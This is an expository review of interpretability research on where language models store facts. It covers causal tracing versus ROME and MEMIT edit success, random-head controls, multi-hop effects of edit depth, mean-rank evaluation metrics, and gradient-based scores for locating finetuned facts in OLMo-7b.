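$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

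where $p$ is the probability of the new, false object. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

At layer 6, where GPT-J is usually edited, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

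ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the failures at the last layer. The scores on reworded prompts are a fairer test. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in those scores, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing effect raised the figure only to 30.3%.

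Injecting a falsehood may also be the wrong kind of edit for this purpose, because it doesn't require finding the old fact. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, here illustrated with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

- tracing reversal, which trains the model to give whatever answer it gave when noise hid the subject;
- fact erasure, which makes "Spain" less probable;
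- fact amplification, which makes "Spain" more probable still;
- fact forcing, which makes the model answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject.

They ran all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of finetuning that limited the size of the weight change. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, the task most like causal tracing itself, but even there it explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in edit success. With ROME, tracing improved the prediction of successful erasure by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is more surprising because removing a fact would seem to require knowing where it is. The main result for injected falsehoods also held for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

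Part of the problem may be that causal tracing can point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing knowledge, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. For the Space Needle, the layer changed from 18 to 14. These are only a few examples, but a measurement that shifts by several layers with the wording cannot predict much about a fact. The weak correlations are therefore evidence against using causal tracing to choose an edit layer, but they don't show whether a better method of locating facts would be more useful.

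### Random places as a control

Wang and Veitch edited attention heads in Alpaca-7B to make it more truthful, and tested whether an edit elsewhere works just as well. They measured success on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier study, they trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true from false answers, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

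To edit these heads, the earlier study took the difference between each head's average activation on true answers and on false ones, and added a multiple of this difference whenever the model generated text. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the selected heads with 16 random draws of 16 heads each. Editing the selected heads produced a far higher score for truthfulness multiplied by informativeness ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Many researchers would have concluded from this result alone that the model represents truthfulness in those heads.

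But the same activations had determined both which heads to edit and how to edit them. A head with a poor probe also gets a poor edit, so the random heads may have failed only because the editing method worked badly on them. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained a small weight change to make true answers more likely relative to false ones, and allowed it to act only through the heads in that set. With these edits, the selected heads and many of the random sets did about as well as training the attention output matrices in all layers, which served as their standard for finetuning the full model.

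They then picked 24 single heads at random. Five of them each matched full finetuning on their own, and none of the five had a high probing accuracy. Location still mattered somewhat, since the other 19 heads did worse. But if about one head in five can match full finetuning, we learn very little about a particular head from success there.

This study targeted truthfulness, a general tendency that affects answers on every topic. Editing a fact about the Space Needle is a stricter test, because the edit has to change one answer without changing related ones, and fewer places in the model may allow that. The study therefore doesn't show that facts can be edited at random heads. But the same control applies to fact edits. An edit supports a claim about where a fact is stored only if equally well-optimised edits elsewhere do worse.

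### Controlling an answer without having stored it

ROME's procedure shows why edits succeed so widely. Suppose layers 3, 5 and 7 each add one unit of evidence for "Seattle" at the token "Needle", and layer 10 adds nothing about the building. ROME searches for any vector $v_*$ that makes the complete model answer "Paris". At layer 10, that vector only has to add clearly more than three units of evidence for "Paris". The edit then works perfectly, although layer 10 never held the original fact and the three layers that did are unchanged. Its success shows that layer 10 can control the answer and can store a fact about the Space Needle.

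Hase and colleagues offer much the same explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. ROME may avoid this difficulty by fitting a new value to whichever layer it edits. The batches of 10,000 facts also suggest that many layers could store a fact, since MEMIT writes all of them into the same few layers, whatever causal tracing would have found for each original fact.

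A failed edit is equally hard to interpret. Meng and colleagues also tried to edit facts in GPT-2 XL through the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues had proposed. After these edits, the model rated the new object more probable than the true one in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before editing. This may be because the neurons have nothing to do with the facts, or because the method of editing them is poor.

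### Does location decide how an edit generalises?

Defenders of localisation can reply that success on the edited prompt is too easy a test. A model that has properly learned a fact should also give it when the prompt is reworded and combine it with other facts. The location of the edit may matter a great deal for these abilities.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. The researchers used ROME to edit facts in GPT-J at four depths, then asked two-hop questions that depended on the edited fact. The first two columns of results give the share of cases in which the new object was more probable than the old one, and the last two give accuracy on the two-hop questions.

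| Edited layer | Original wording | Reworded | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 92.5% | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 73.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% |

When tested with the original wording, all four layers look like good places for the fact, but their results on two-hop questions differ greatly. He and colleagues explain this by the order in which the model computes. Suppose an edit makes the model treat the Eiffel Tower as the world's tallest building, and the model is then asked which country the tallest building is in. It has to reach "Eiffel Tower" early enough for later layers to look up "France". If the edit is at layer 20, the layers that could have supplied "France" may already have run.

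The fall from 28.3% to 3.3% does not clearly support this explanation, because late edits also did worse on direct questions. When a reworded question asked only for the edited first hop, the model was right 92.5% of the time after an edit at layer 5 but only 31.7% after one at layer 20. The last column, where the edit concerned the second hop (for example, that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain), is more convincing. Accuracy on direct questions also fell with depth, from 79.7% to 28.1%, but accuracy on two-hop questions rose. The explanation predicts this rise, because a question about "the tallest building in the world" never mentions the Burj Khalifa, so the edit can take effect only after the model has worked out which building it is. However, the counts are small, rising from about 14 correct answers to about 36 out of 359 questions.

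Writing the same fact into six layers at once raised accuracy on second-hop edits to 39.8%. But it also damaged the model badly. After an edit at layer 5, the model still favored the true object for 76.3% of similar subjects, compared with 17.0% after the six-layer edit. *ACE* (2025) chooses different layers for different roles in a multi-hop question. Its performance fell by 40.45% when the edits skipped the two layers ranked most important for supplying answers.

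These results concern where a new fact is useful, which may not be where pretraining stored the old one. They suggest why pretraining might favor early layers for facts that often serve as a first hop. Tracing and editing also still roughly agree on location. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Both methods pointed to early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, but the best layers for editing didn't exactly match those found by tracing, so Park and Jo chose the editing layers by trial and error. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) looks for one layer that would work for nearly every edit. Such a layer would greatly reduce searching, but it couldn't show where the model stored any particular fact, because it would be the same layer for almost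 all of them.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply most directly to Hase and colleagues in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, and attribute this to how it locates facts. They argue that because tracing selects components by their effect on the output, it tends to find those that extract an answer from the residual stream instead of those that first put it there. To find the components that look up the fact, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations and selected the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

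They then finetuned only the selected components to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in three models with seven to nine billion weights. For comparison, they finetuned components selected by causal tracing, random components with the same total number of weights, and the whole model. When asked about the edited athletes in a multiple-choice format not used in training, the models edited at the lookup MLPs gave the new sport more often than all the others, by more than 40%. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested the other half. As much as 63% of the supposedly overwritten knowledge came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits at the lookup MLPs. Probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from early layers of the models edited using causal tracing, so the old fact had survived,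 as in the example of layer 10.

Here, editing the chosen location worked better than editing random ones when the edits changed individual facts. The advantage was much smaller when the edit made the model treat every player of one sport as a golfer. This may be because a model can apply such a general rule at many points, including after it has retrieved the original sport.

Edits to the lookup MLPs may still generalise well because those MLPs come before the components that extract the answer, not because they store the fact. He and colleagues found that edits to earlier layers generally survive rewording better. Comparing against edits to random components across the whole network doesn't rule this out. A stricter control would edit equally early MLPs in layers where the probes' accuracy does not rise.

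## How is a model's grasp of an implication measured by rank?

When He and colleagues edited layer 20 of GPT-J, the model correctly answered only 3.3% of the two-hop questions that had the edited fact as their first hop. That figure doesn't show whether the right answer ranked just below the top or much lower in the other cases. Implications are often only partly learned, so Feng and colleagues use a finer measure, the mean rank of the correct answer.

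### From probabilities to a mean rank

Take a test set of $m$ prompts $p_1, \dots, p_m$ with correct answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$. Feng and colleagues collect all the different answers in the set and use them as the list of options $O$ for every prompt. For each prompt, they compute the probability of each option as a continuation and sort the options from most to least probable. The rank of the correct answer is its position in that order, counted from 0. Leaving ties aside, this is the number of options with a higher probability:

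$$r_i = \#\{\,o \in O : P(o \mid p_i) > P(a_i \mid p_i)\,\}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m r_i .$$

Suppose a test set covers five invented people, each from a city with a different language. The table gives made-up probabilities for three of the prompts, which all have the form "The people in the city John Doe is from speak".

| Person's city | Correct answer | French | Japanese | Arabic | Thai | Swahili | Rank |
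|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Japanese | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bangkok | Thai | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Nairobi | Swahili | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 |

The mean rank over these three prompts is $(0 + 2 + 3)/3$, or about 1.67. The rows don't add up to 1 because the model also gives some probability to continuations outside the list, such as "English" or "a", which the measure ignores.

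### The chance level

If a model has no information about a person, the correct answer is equally likely to be in any of the $n$ positions, and its average rank is

$$\frac{0 + 1 + \dots + (n-1)}{n} = \frac{n-1}{2}.$$

Random guessing gives an average rank of 2 with five options, so the 1.67 in the example is hardly better than guessing. With 20 options, the number in the two-hop tests of Feng and colleagues, guessing gives 9.5. Before any finetuning, OLMo-7b had mean ranks of 9.20 and 9.10 on the two sets of facts and 9.25 and 9.50 on their implications. The mean rank over twenty independent random orderings would typically differ from 9.5 by about 1.3, so all four figures are consistent with a model that knows nothing about these people.

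Real models don't order the options at random. In the table, French ranks high under every prompt and Swahili ranks low. In the two-hop tests, a fixed preference like this cancels out. Each of the 20 answers is correct for only one prompt, so a model that orders the options the same way every time puts the correct answer in each position once, and its mean rank is exactly 9.5. The cancellation isn't guaranteed in the experiments with invented relations, where 80 names share 20 animals as answers. If the random assignment happens to make the animals the model ranks highest correct more often, the mean falls a little below 9.5 even if the model has learned nothing. The same model's score before training is therefore a safer baseline than the formula.

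### Very different results with the same average

Feng and colleagues' main graft reached a mean rank of 1.13 on counterfactual implications. A model could get that average by ranking the right answer first about 94% of the time and last otherwise, or by never ranking it first and nearly always ranking it second. The table compares these two cases with random ordering of 20 options. Reciprocal rank is $1/(r+1)$, where $r$ is the rank counted from 0, so first place scores 1 and second place scores one half.

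| Measure | 94% first, 6% last | 87% second, 13% third | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 1.13 | 1.13 | 9.5 |
| Correct answer first | 94% | 0% | 5% |
| Correct answer in top five | 94% | 100% | 25% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

More generally, every answer that misses first place adds at least 1 and at most $n-1$ to the sum of ranks. The share $A$ of answers in first place must therefore satisfy

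$$1 - \bar r \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1 - \frac{\bar r}{n-1}.$$

If the mean rank is 0.10, at least 90% of the answers must be in first place, but if it is 1 or higher, there may be none in first place.

Mean rank has a simple interpretation in terms of pairs. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer that a scoring method puts in the right order. With one correct answer at rank $r$ among $n$ options, this share is $1 - r/(n-1)$. In both of the cases above, a mean rank of 1.13 among 20 options thus means that the correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

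How impressive that is depends on the wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues warn that randomly chosen wrong answers are often too easy to reject, and they mostly use answers that the model itself has generated. The cities in the two-hop tests show why this matters. If we count Istanbul as European, the list contains eight cities in Asia, eight in Europe, three in Africa and one in South America. Suppose a model learned only the right continent for each person, put that continent's languages first, and ordered them at random. Its expected mean rank would be

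$$\frac{8 \times 3.5 + 8 \times 3.5 + 3 \times 1 + 1 \times 0}{20} = 2.95,$$

although it would put only 20% of the right answers first. A drop from 9.5 to 3 shows that some information about the person has got through, but it may be much less than the name of the city. This particular shortcut doesn't work for the animals, since Feng and colleagues assigned them to cities at random.

### Two rival answers to one prompt

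In the graft experiment, each name has an original answer from one training set and a counterfactual answer from the other. Feng and colleagues compute a separate mean rank for each type of answer. The two answers can't both have rank 0 for the same prompt unless the random reassignment gave that name the same answer again, which should happen for about one name in 20.

Suppose the counterfactual answer always comes first and the model knows nothing about the original one. Where the two differ, the original is equally likely to be in any position from 1 to 19 and averages 10. Counting the one case in 20 where they coincide, the average is

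$$\tfrac{1}{20}\times 0 + \tfrac{19}{20}\times 10 = 9.5,$$

which is again the chance level. So a losing answer with a mean rank of 9.5 is simply unknown to the model, and there is no reason to think that training suppressed it. Suppression would push it towards 19, while a mean clearly below 9.5 suggests that the model has kept or acquired some knowledge of it.

The two mean ranks together also help distinguish kinds of mixture. If the two answers take the top two places on every prompt, their mean ranks add up to about 1. If each answer comes first on half the prompts and the model ranks the other at chance on those prompts, both means are close to 5. Values in between could come from many combinations, so it would be better to report how often each answer ranks above the other on the same prompt.

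### Top-five accuracy and log-probability

Nief and colleagues rank the right token against the whole vocabulary rather than a closed list. They count a prediction as correct if that token, usually the start of an actor's name, is among the five most probable next tokens. They give three reasons for not requiring it to rank first. Their models sometimes gave high probability to names from the prompt or to common words such as "the", which the researchers interpret as uncertainty. A name can also start with several different tokens, such as "R", "Rob" or "Robert". Finally, a wrong name sometimes ranked first with the right one just behind it.

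Mean rank on a closed list avoids the first problem because "the" is not on the list. It also distinguishes a right answer ranked second from one ranked much lower. A top-five cutoff treats very different predictions alike. In one sample output from a Gemma model with only some of the finetuned weights, "John" had a probability of 90.1%, and the right name, "Uta", was fifth with 0.8%. In another, the right name, "Jennifer", came first with 70.6%, yet both outputs count as successes. Nief and colleagues also tried cutoffs of 1, 10 and 100 and found the same overall pattern, although grafts at a single place in the prompt looked weaker under stricter cutoffs.

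They also report mean rank over the whole vocabulary, where a few failures can dominate the average. In a test of 1,000 prompts, a single answer at position 40,000 adds 40 to the mean. In a list of 20, the worst possible rank is 19.

Log-probability can change even when the order of the options does not. Feng and colleagues score individual components by the log-probability of the answer's first token, which changes smoothly with the weights. But it also rises when a model merely becomes more likely to name any language. If training raises the probability of all five languages in the first example by 50%, the log-probability of every correct answer rises by about 0.41, and the ranks stay the same.

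Unlike mean rank, reciprocal rank clearly separates first places from second places in the table above. But it is a poor measure of early progress. Moving an answer from last place to the middle of a list of 20 improves its rank by about 10 but its reciprocal rank by only about 0.05. Mean rank is therefore more sensitive when a model is just beginning to learn an implication. For claims that the model gets the answer right, the share of first places is more informative.

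### Ranking as a test of factual knowledge

Tests of what models learned in pretraining also rank answers from closed lists. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) inserts each option into a sentence and compares the log-likelihoods of the complete sentences. In its example, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, ahead of Bandar Seri Begawan at −7.1, Thimphu at −8.4 and Buenos Aires at −9.8. Ranking the answers by their probability given the prompt would produce the same order, because the sentences are identical up to the answer, which comes last.

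BEAR contains 7,731 such items. Wiland and colleagues count only how often the correct answer ranks first, which they consider enough when the list of answers is closed. The best of the 22 models they tested, Llama-2-13b, scored 66.9%, compared with 4.7% for random guessing. They also made every answer in a list correct equally often, the same balance that cancels out a fixed preference in the two-hop tests. An earlier benchmark lacked this balance, and "Antarctica" was the right answer to 72% of its questions about continents.

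Their results give two reasons for caution when using ranks. One is that a model's accuracy can depend on how a question is worded. When they replaced "The capital of" with a phrase about the seat of government, a BERT model's accuracy on a set of questions about capitals dropped by about 80%, while Llama 2 models showed no such drop. Feng and colleagues use one sentence pattern for each kind of fact and one for its implications, so their mean ranks apply to those wordings.

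The other concerns answers of several tokens. Restricting a test to single-token answers would have excluded 88% of country names for RoBERTa models, so researchers need a way to score longer ones. Summing the tokens' log-probabilities tends to penalize long answers, but Wiland and colleagues found that averaging them worked worse. Once a model has produced the first token of a word like "souvenir", the remaining tokens are nearly certain, so including them in the average makes the whole word look more probable than it is.

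### What a closed list leaves out

Ranking a set of possible answers always puts one first, even if the model was about to write something else. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) document an extreme case in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. They showed Qwen models a multiple-choice question and asked how many out of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In one example, the model was virtually certain to begin its reply with "A", because it was answering the multiple-choice question first. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion. The forecasts calculated from those numbers predicted readers' success no better than chance. When the researchers started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the forecasts became somewhat informative.

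A ranking can still be useful when the options' total probability is tiny. In another test, the same researchers asked Qwen models whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. "True" and "False" together typically had a probability below one in ten million, yet the balance between them gave correct answers a higher score than incorrect ones 86% of the time. Feng and colleagues' prompts are unfinished sentences that call for a language, a name or an animal, which makes the failure with the letter "A" unlikely. Reporting the options' total probability alongside the mean rank would show whether that failure occurred.

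Scoring only the first token of each option is also risky because options can share that token. When Guo and colleagues put a space before each option in a rating task, the options' total first-token probability in one model rose from almost nothing to 99.4%, but all five options then began with the same space token and couldn't be distinguished by their scores. The datasets of Feng and colleagues avoid this problem because every answer has a different first token. Their ranks use the probability of the continuation, and only their component scores rely on the first token.

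Preferences for certain answers remain a problem even though they cancel out at the chance level. Suppose finetuning makes Swahili 30 times more probable for the person from Nairobi, raising it from 0.001 to 0.03. In the first example it would still be behind French, Arabic and Japanese, while a much smaller push could put French first for someone from Paris. One remedy is to compare each option with its probability under a neutral prompt $p_0$ that contains no information about the person, and to rank the options by

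$$\log P(o \mid p) - \log P(o \mid p_0).$$

This measures how much the name changes the model's expectations, which is closer to what researchers want to know in an experiment on learning, but it is a less direct measure of what the model would write.

### Ranking an answer and giving it

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) points out that when a model ranks answers instead of writing them, researchers don't have to extract the answer from surrounding text, and the result doesn't depend on how they sample from the model. But a model can rank an answer first on a list and still hardly ever write it, because the list leaves out most of the other answers the model could write.

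Gekhman and colleagues asked three models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 9% of the questions, a probe trained on the model's internal activations ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But a probe can use information that the model itself doesn't. Mean rank is closer to behaviour because it uses the model's own output probabilities, though neither method tests whether the model would bring up the answer on its own.

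Ranking can also underestimate what a model can do when asked. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, gave 95 models nearly 89,000 multiple-choice questions in two forms. In one, the model saw the options and chose one. In the other, the researchers turned each option into a statement and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability. Small models often did better at ranking than at choosing. As models grew, choosing improved sharply and ranking only slowly, so large models did far better at choosing.

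Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Bondielli and colleagues used perplexity, which averages over tokens, and averaging did worse in BEAR. Choosing from visible options may also be easier. Feng and colleagues' mean rank is closer to the statement test, because their models never see the list. A model with a mediocre mean rank could therefore still pick the right language if shown all 20.

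## Which weight changes carry a newly finetuned fact?

Finetuning a model on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" changes weights in every layer, but probably only some of these changes help the model name the language spoken in John Doe's city. Feng and colleagues developed a method to find those changes. It also identifies the parts of the network that use the new weights, even if finetuning hardly changed those parts.

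### Storing, querying and using the fact

The extractive structures framework describes three groups of components. Informative components store the new fact as a weight change, so that an input representing "John Doe" now produces an output representing "Tokyo". Upstream components process the prompt and supply that input. Downstream components turn the output into "Japanese". Only the informative components have to change during finetuning, because a pretrained model can already process names and associate Tokyo with the language spoken there.

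Each group has its own score. Let $R$ be the log-probability that the old model gives to the first token of the right answer, here "Japanese". A component $C$ has weights $W_C$ and turns an input $z_C$ into an output $y_C = f_C(z_C, W_C)$. A prime marks the same quantity in the finetuned model, and $R[v \leftarrow v']$ is the log-probability after one replaces $v$ with $v'$ and lets the rest of the old model run as usual. The informative score is

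$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R.$$

To test a single component, one grafts its finetuned weights into the old model and measures how much more probable "Japanese" becomes. Each component belongs to one token position, so the new weights apply only at that token.

The downstream score is

$$D_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z'_C, W_C)] - R.$$

Here the component keeps its old weights but receives the input it would get in the finetuned model, where the earlier layers have changed. An MLP that already turned "Tokyo" into "Japanese" before finetuning gets a high score because "Tokyo" now reaches it.

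An upstream component is harder to detect, since its output may be the same before and after finetuning. The difference is that later layers now depend on that output more. Feng and colleagues first measure a component's importance by replacing its output with its average over the dataset, $y^*_C$, and recording how far the log-probability falls. The upstream score is the importance of the component when the later layers have their finetuned weights, minus its importance when they have their old ones:

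$$U_C = \big(R[W_{\text{late}} \leftarrow W'_{\text{late}}] - R[W_{\text{late}} \leftarrow W'_{\text{late}},\, y_C \leftarrow y^*_C]\big) - \big(R - R[y_C \leftarrow y^*_C]\big).$$

Suppose that in the old model the log-probability of "Japanese" is −4.0, and −4.2 with the component's output averaged. With finetuned later layers, they are −1.0 and −3.5. The component's importance rises from 0.2 to 2.5, so its upstream score is 2.3. A component that only detects that the sentence calls for a language would be about equally important in both cases, so it would score close to zero.

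### Gradient times weight change

Computing these scores exactly would take at least one separate run of the model per component. On the ten-token prompt about John Doe, the MLPs of OLMo-7b's 32 layers alone make 320 components, and the attention heads add many more. Feng and colleagues therefore use a linear approximation,

$$R[v \leftarrow v_1] - R[v \leftarrow v_2] \approx \frac{\partial R}{\partial v}\,(v_1 - v_2),$$

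which turns the informative score into

$$I_C \approx \frac{\partial R}{\partial W_C}\,(W'_C - W_C).$$

This calculation multiplies each weight's gradient by the amount that finetuning changed that weight, and adds up the products. The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability would rise if the weight increased slightly. The calculation needs little compute because one forward pass and one backward pass, the same two steps that training uses, give the gradients of all the weights at once. The downstream score takes three forward passes and one backward pass.

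The simplest weight change, an outer product $ba^\top$, shows what the informative score picks up. If the component just multiplies its input by $W_C$, and $q = \partial R/\partial y_C$ is the gradient for its output, then

$$I_C \approx \langle q, b\rangle\,\langle a, z_C\rangle .$$

The first factor is large only if adding $b$ to the output makes "Japanese" more probable, which depends on the later layers. The second is large only if the input matches $a$, which depends on the earlier layers. A component could therefore link John Doe to Tokyo perfectly and still score zero if no later layer uses the result. A high informative score shows that a weight change is useful for this implication, but a low score doesn't show that the fact is absent.

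The upstream score as defined above has no such shortcut, because each component would need its own mixture of old and new layers. Feng and colleagues instead take the gradient from the fully finetuned model. This substitute is faster to compute, but it also reflects changes in the component itself and in the layers before it. Another advantage is that, for small weight changes, the substitute and the other two linear scores add up to the change in the component's importance, which suggests that their sizes are comparable.

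Gradients at the old weights describe the effect of small steps, but finetuning may take larger ones. Suppose an implication needs changes in two components at once, so that the log-probability rises by $3st$ when the first component has moved a fraction $s$ of the way to its new weights and the second a fraction $t$. Both gradients are zero at the start, where $s = t = 0$, so neither component gets any credit, although together they add 3. The exact informative score would also give them no credit, since it changes one component at a time. The opposite error occurs when two components each hold the whole fact. Both get full credit, even if the second adds almost nothing once the first is in place.

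### Twenty people and twenty cities

Feng and colleagues built both of their two-hop datasets from 20 invented people, with names like Grace Miller and Ethan Parker, and 20 real cities, each with a language and a landmark. They paired the people with the cities at random. The table shows the text given to the model if Grace Miller is paired with Paris.

| | New fact as first hop | New fact as second hop |
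|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | Grace Miller lives in | The mayor of Paris is |
| Trained answer | Paris | Grace Miller |
| Test prompt | The people in the city Grace Miller is from speak | The mayor of the city that contains Eiffel Tower is |
| Correct answer | French | Grace Miller |
| Chain | Grace Miller → Paris → French | Eiffel Tower → Paris → Grace Miller |

In both datasets, the model has to supply the other hop from pretraining, and the test prompt doesn't contain the word "Paris".

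They started from a checkpoint of OLMo-7b saved just before annealing, the last phase of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls to zero. They were concerned that annealing might interfere with finetuning. They trained on the 20 sentences for 8 epochs (passes through the data), with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and eight sentences per update, which comes to little more than 20 updates. They froze the embeddings and the matrix that converts the final vector into token probabilities, so the facts had to be stored in the layers.

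Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate at which the model handled the implications most reliably, so their maps describe finetuning runs in which the model could use the new facts. At a rate of $10^{-5}$, the model learned the training sentences about as well, but the correct answers to the implications ranked clearly lower. A run at another rate might store the same sentences elsewhere.

### Where the scores are high

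When the new fact was the first hop, early and middle MLPs at the person's name had the highest informative scores, and late MLPs and attention heads at the last token of the prompt had the high downstream scores. When the new fact was the second hop, early and middle MLPs at the landmark's name had high upstream scores, and late MLPs at the last token had high informative scores.

So whichever hop is new, the early and middle layers link a name to a city, and the late layers link the city to the answer. Feng and colleagues had predicted this pattern from earlier studies of pretrained models, which found that models often recall the two hops one after the other. The agreement between the datasets is better evidence than either map alone, because the places that finetuning changed in one experiment match places that only gained importance in the other.

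Both tokens of a name had high informative scores, which was somewhat unexpected because causal tracing had emphasised the last token. This may be because all 20 first names are different, so "Grace" is enough to identify Grace Miller, while two of the people share the surname Foster. If several people were called Grace, the model could not identify the right one until it reached the surname.

Late attention heads at the last token also had informative scores in both datasets, which suggests that heads store some of the new facts and don't just move information around. However, the scores use log-probability, which weakens this evidence. In the second-hop dataset, the same 20 names are the answers in training and testing, so a weight change that only makes all 20 more probable after "The mayor of" would give late heads and late MLPs positive informative scores. Subtracting the average log-probability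 of the other 19 names from that of the correct name would remove this effect.

### Freezing and resetting layers

A more direct test uses real weight changes and the correct answer's mean rank among the 20 options, which a general preference for all 20 can't improve. Feng and colleagues repeated the finetuning with either the first 24 or the last 8 of the 32 layers frozen at their pretrained weights. In a variant, they finetuned all layers and then reset one of the two groups to its pretrained weights. The table gives the mean ranks, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 9.5.

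| | First hop: fact | First hop: implication | Second hop: fact | Second hop: implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| All layers finetuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 frozen during finetuning | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 frozen during finetuning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24 reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
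| Last 8 reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |

Freezing either the first 24 layers or the last 8 left the mean rank of the facts themselves at 0.00. But with the first 24 frozen, the mean rank of first-hop implications worsened from 0.00 to 6.50, and with the last 8 frozen, that of second-hop implications worsened from 1.80 to 6.60. In each case the other kind of implication still ranked well.

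The order of computation can explain both failures, just as He and colleagues used it to explain the results of their edits in GPT-J. If only the last 8 layers can learn where Grace Miller lives, "Paris" appears too late for the model to look up "French". If only the first 24 can learn who the mayor of Paris is, the model has already passed most of them when it works out which city contains the Eiffel Tower.

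Even in the failures, the mean ranks of 6.50 and 6.60 are somewhat better than guessing. One possible reason is that related words have similar output vectors, so a late layer that pushes the model towards "Paris" may also push it slightly towards "French".

The perfect scores for the facts are less impressive than they seem, because each fact is tested with the same prompt used in training. But the first-hop implication changes "lives in" to "is from", so with the first 24 layers frozen, some of the errors could come from the new wording rather than the language. Asking directly for the city that Grace Miller is from would separate the two problems, but Feng and colleagues don't report that test.

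Freezing the first 24 layers during finetuning shows that the last 8 can store a new fact. Training keeps reducing the error with whatever weights it can still change, so the last 8 learn the entire fact. When all layers train together, the last 8 have less left to learn. Resetting the first 24 afterwards shows how much of the fact ordinary finetuning put in the last 8, because no further training makes up for the loss. The difference is large for first-hop facts, with a mean rank of 0.00 after freezing and 5.10 after resetting. Ordinary finetuning put only part of the fact about where Grace Miller lives in the last 8 layers, even though they can store all of it.

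Resetting one group is the same as grafting the other group's weight changes into the old model, so it also tests whether those changes are sufficient. For first-hop facts, the changes in the first 24 layers were sufficient for both the fact and its implication. For second-hop facts, either group alone nearly sufficed for recall, with mean ranks of 0.10 and 0.95, so ordinary finetuning had stored these facts more than once. But only the changes in the last 8 layers supported the implication. With only the early changes, the model recalled the mayors slightly better than with only the late changes, but did far worse on the question about the landmark. Testing only direct recall would therefore have identified the wrong layers as the source of the implication.

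Feng and colleagues conclude that ordinary finetuning stores facts across all layers, but disproportionately in the early and middle ones. The comparison doesn't quite support "disproportionately", because one group has 24 layers and the other has 8. Resetting the larger group would remove more of a fact even if every layer held an equal share. Comparing several groups of eight layers would show whether the early and middle layers hold more than their share.

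The table also has few figures, and all are multiples of 0.05, as one run over 20 prompts would produce, so they probably come from single runs. Large differences, such as that between 0.10 and 6.60, are unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of about one rank could come from a couple of prompts. Feng and colleagues found that Llama-3-8b, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B can also draw such implications at suitable learning rates, though less well when the new fact is the second hop, but they give layer results only for OLMo-7b.

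Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) ran a similar experiment on LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 7B in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, with partly different results. They finetuned the models on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton, then reset the weight changes layer by layer, starting from either end of the network. When the models had been trained on plain statements, simple recall depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while answering multiple-choice questions about the same facts depended on changes in the lowest third. Both regions are within the 24 layers that Feng and colleagues treat as one group, so some of the changes in that group may support recall and little else.

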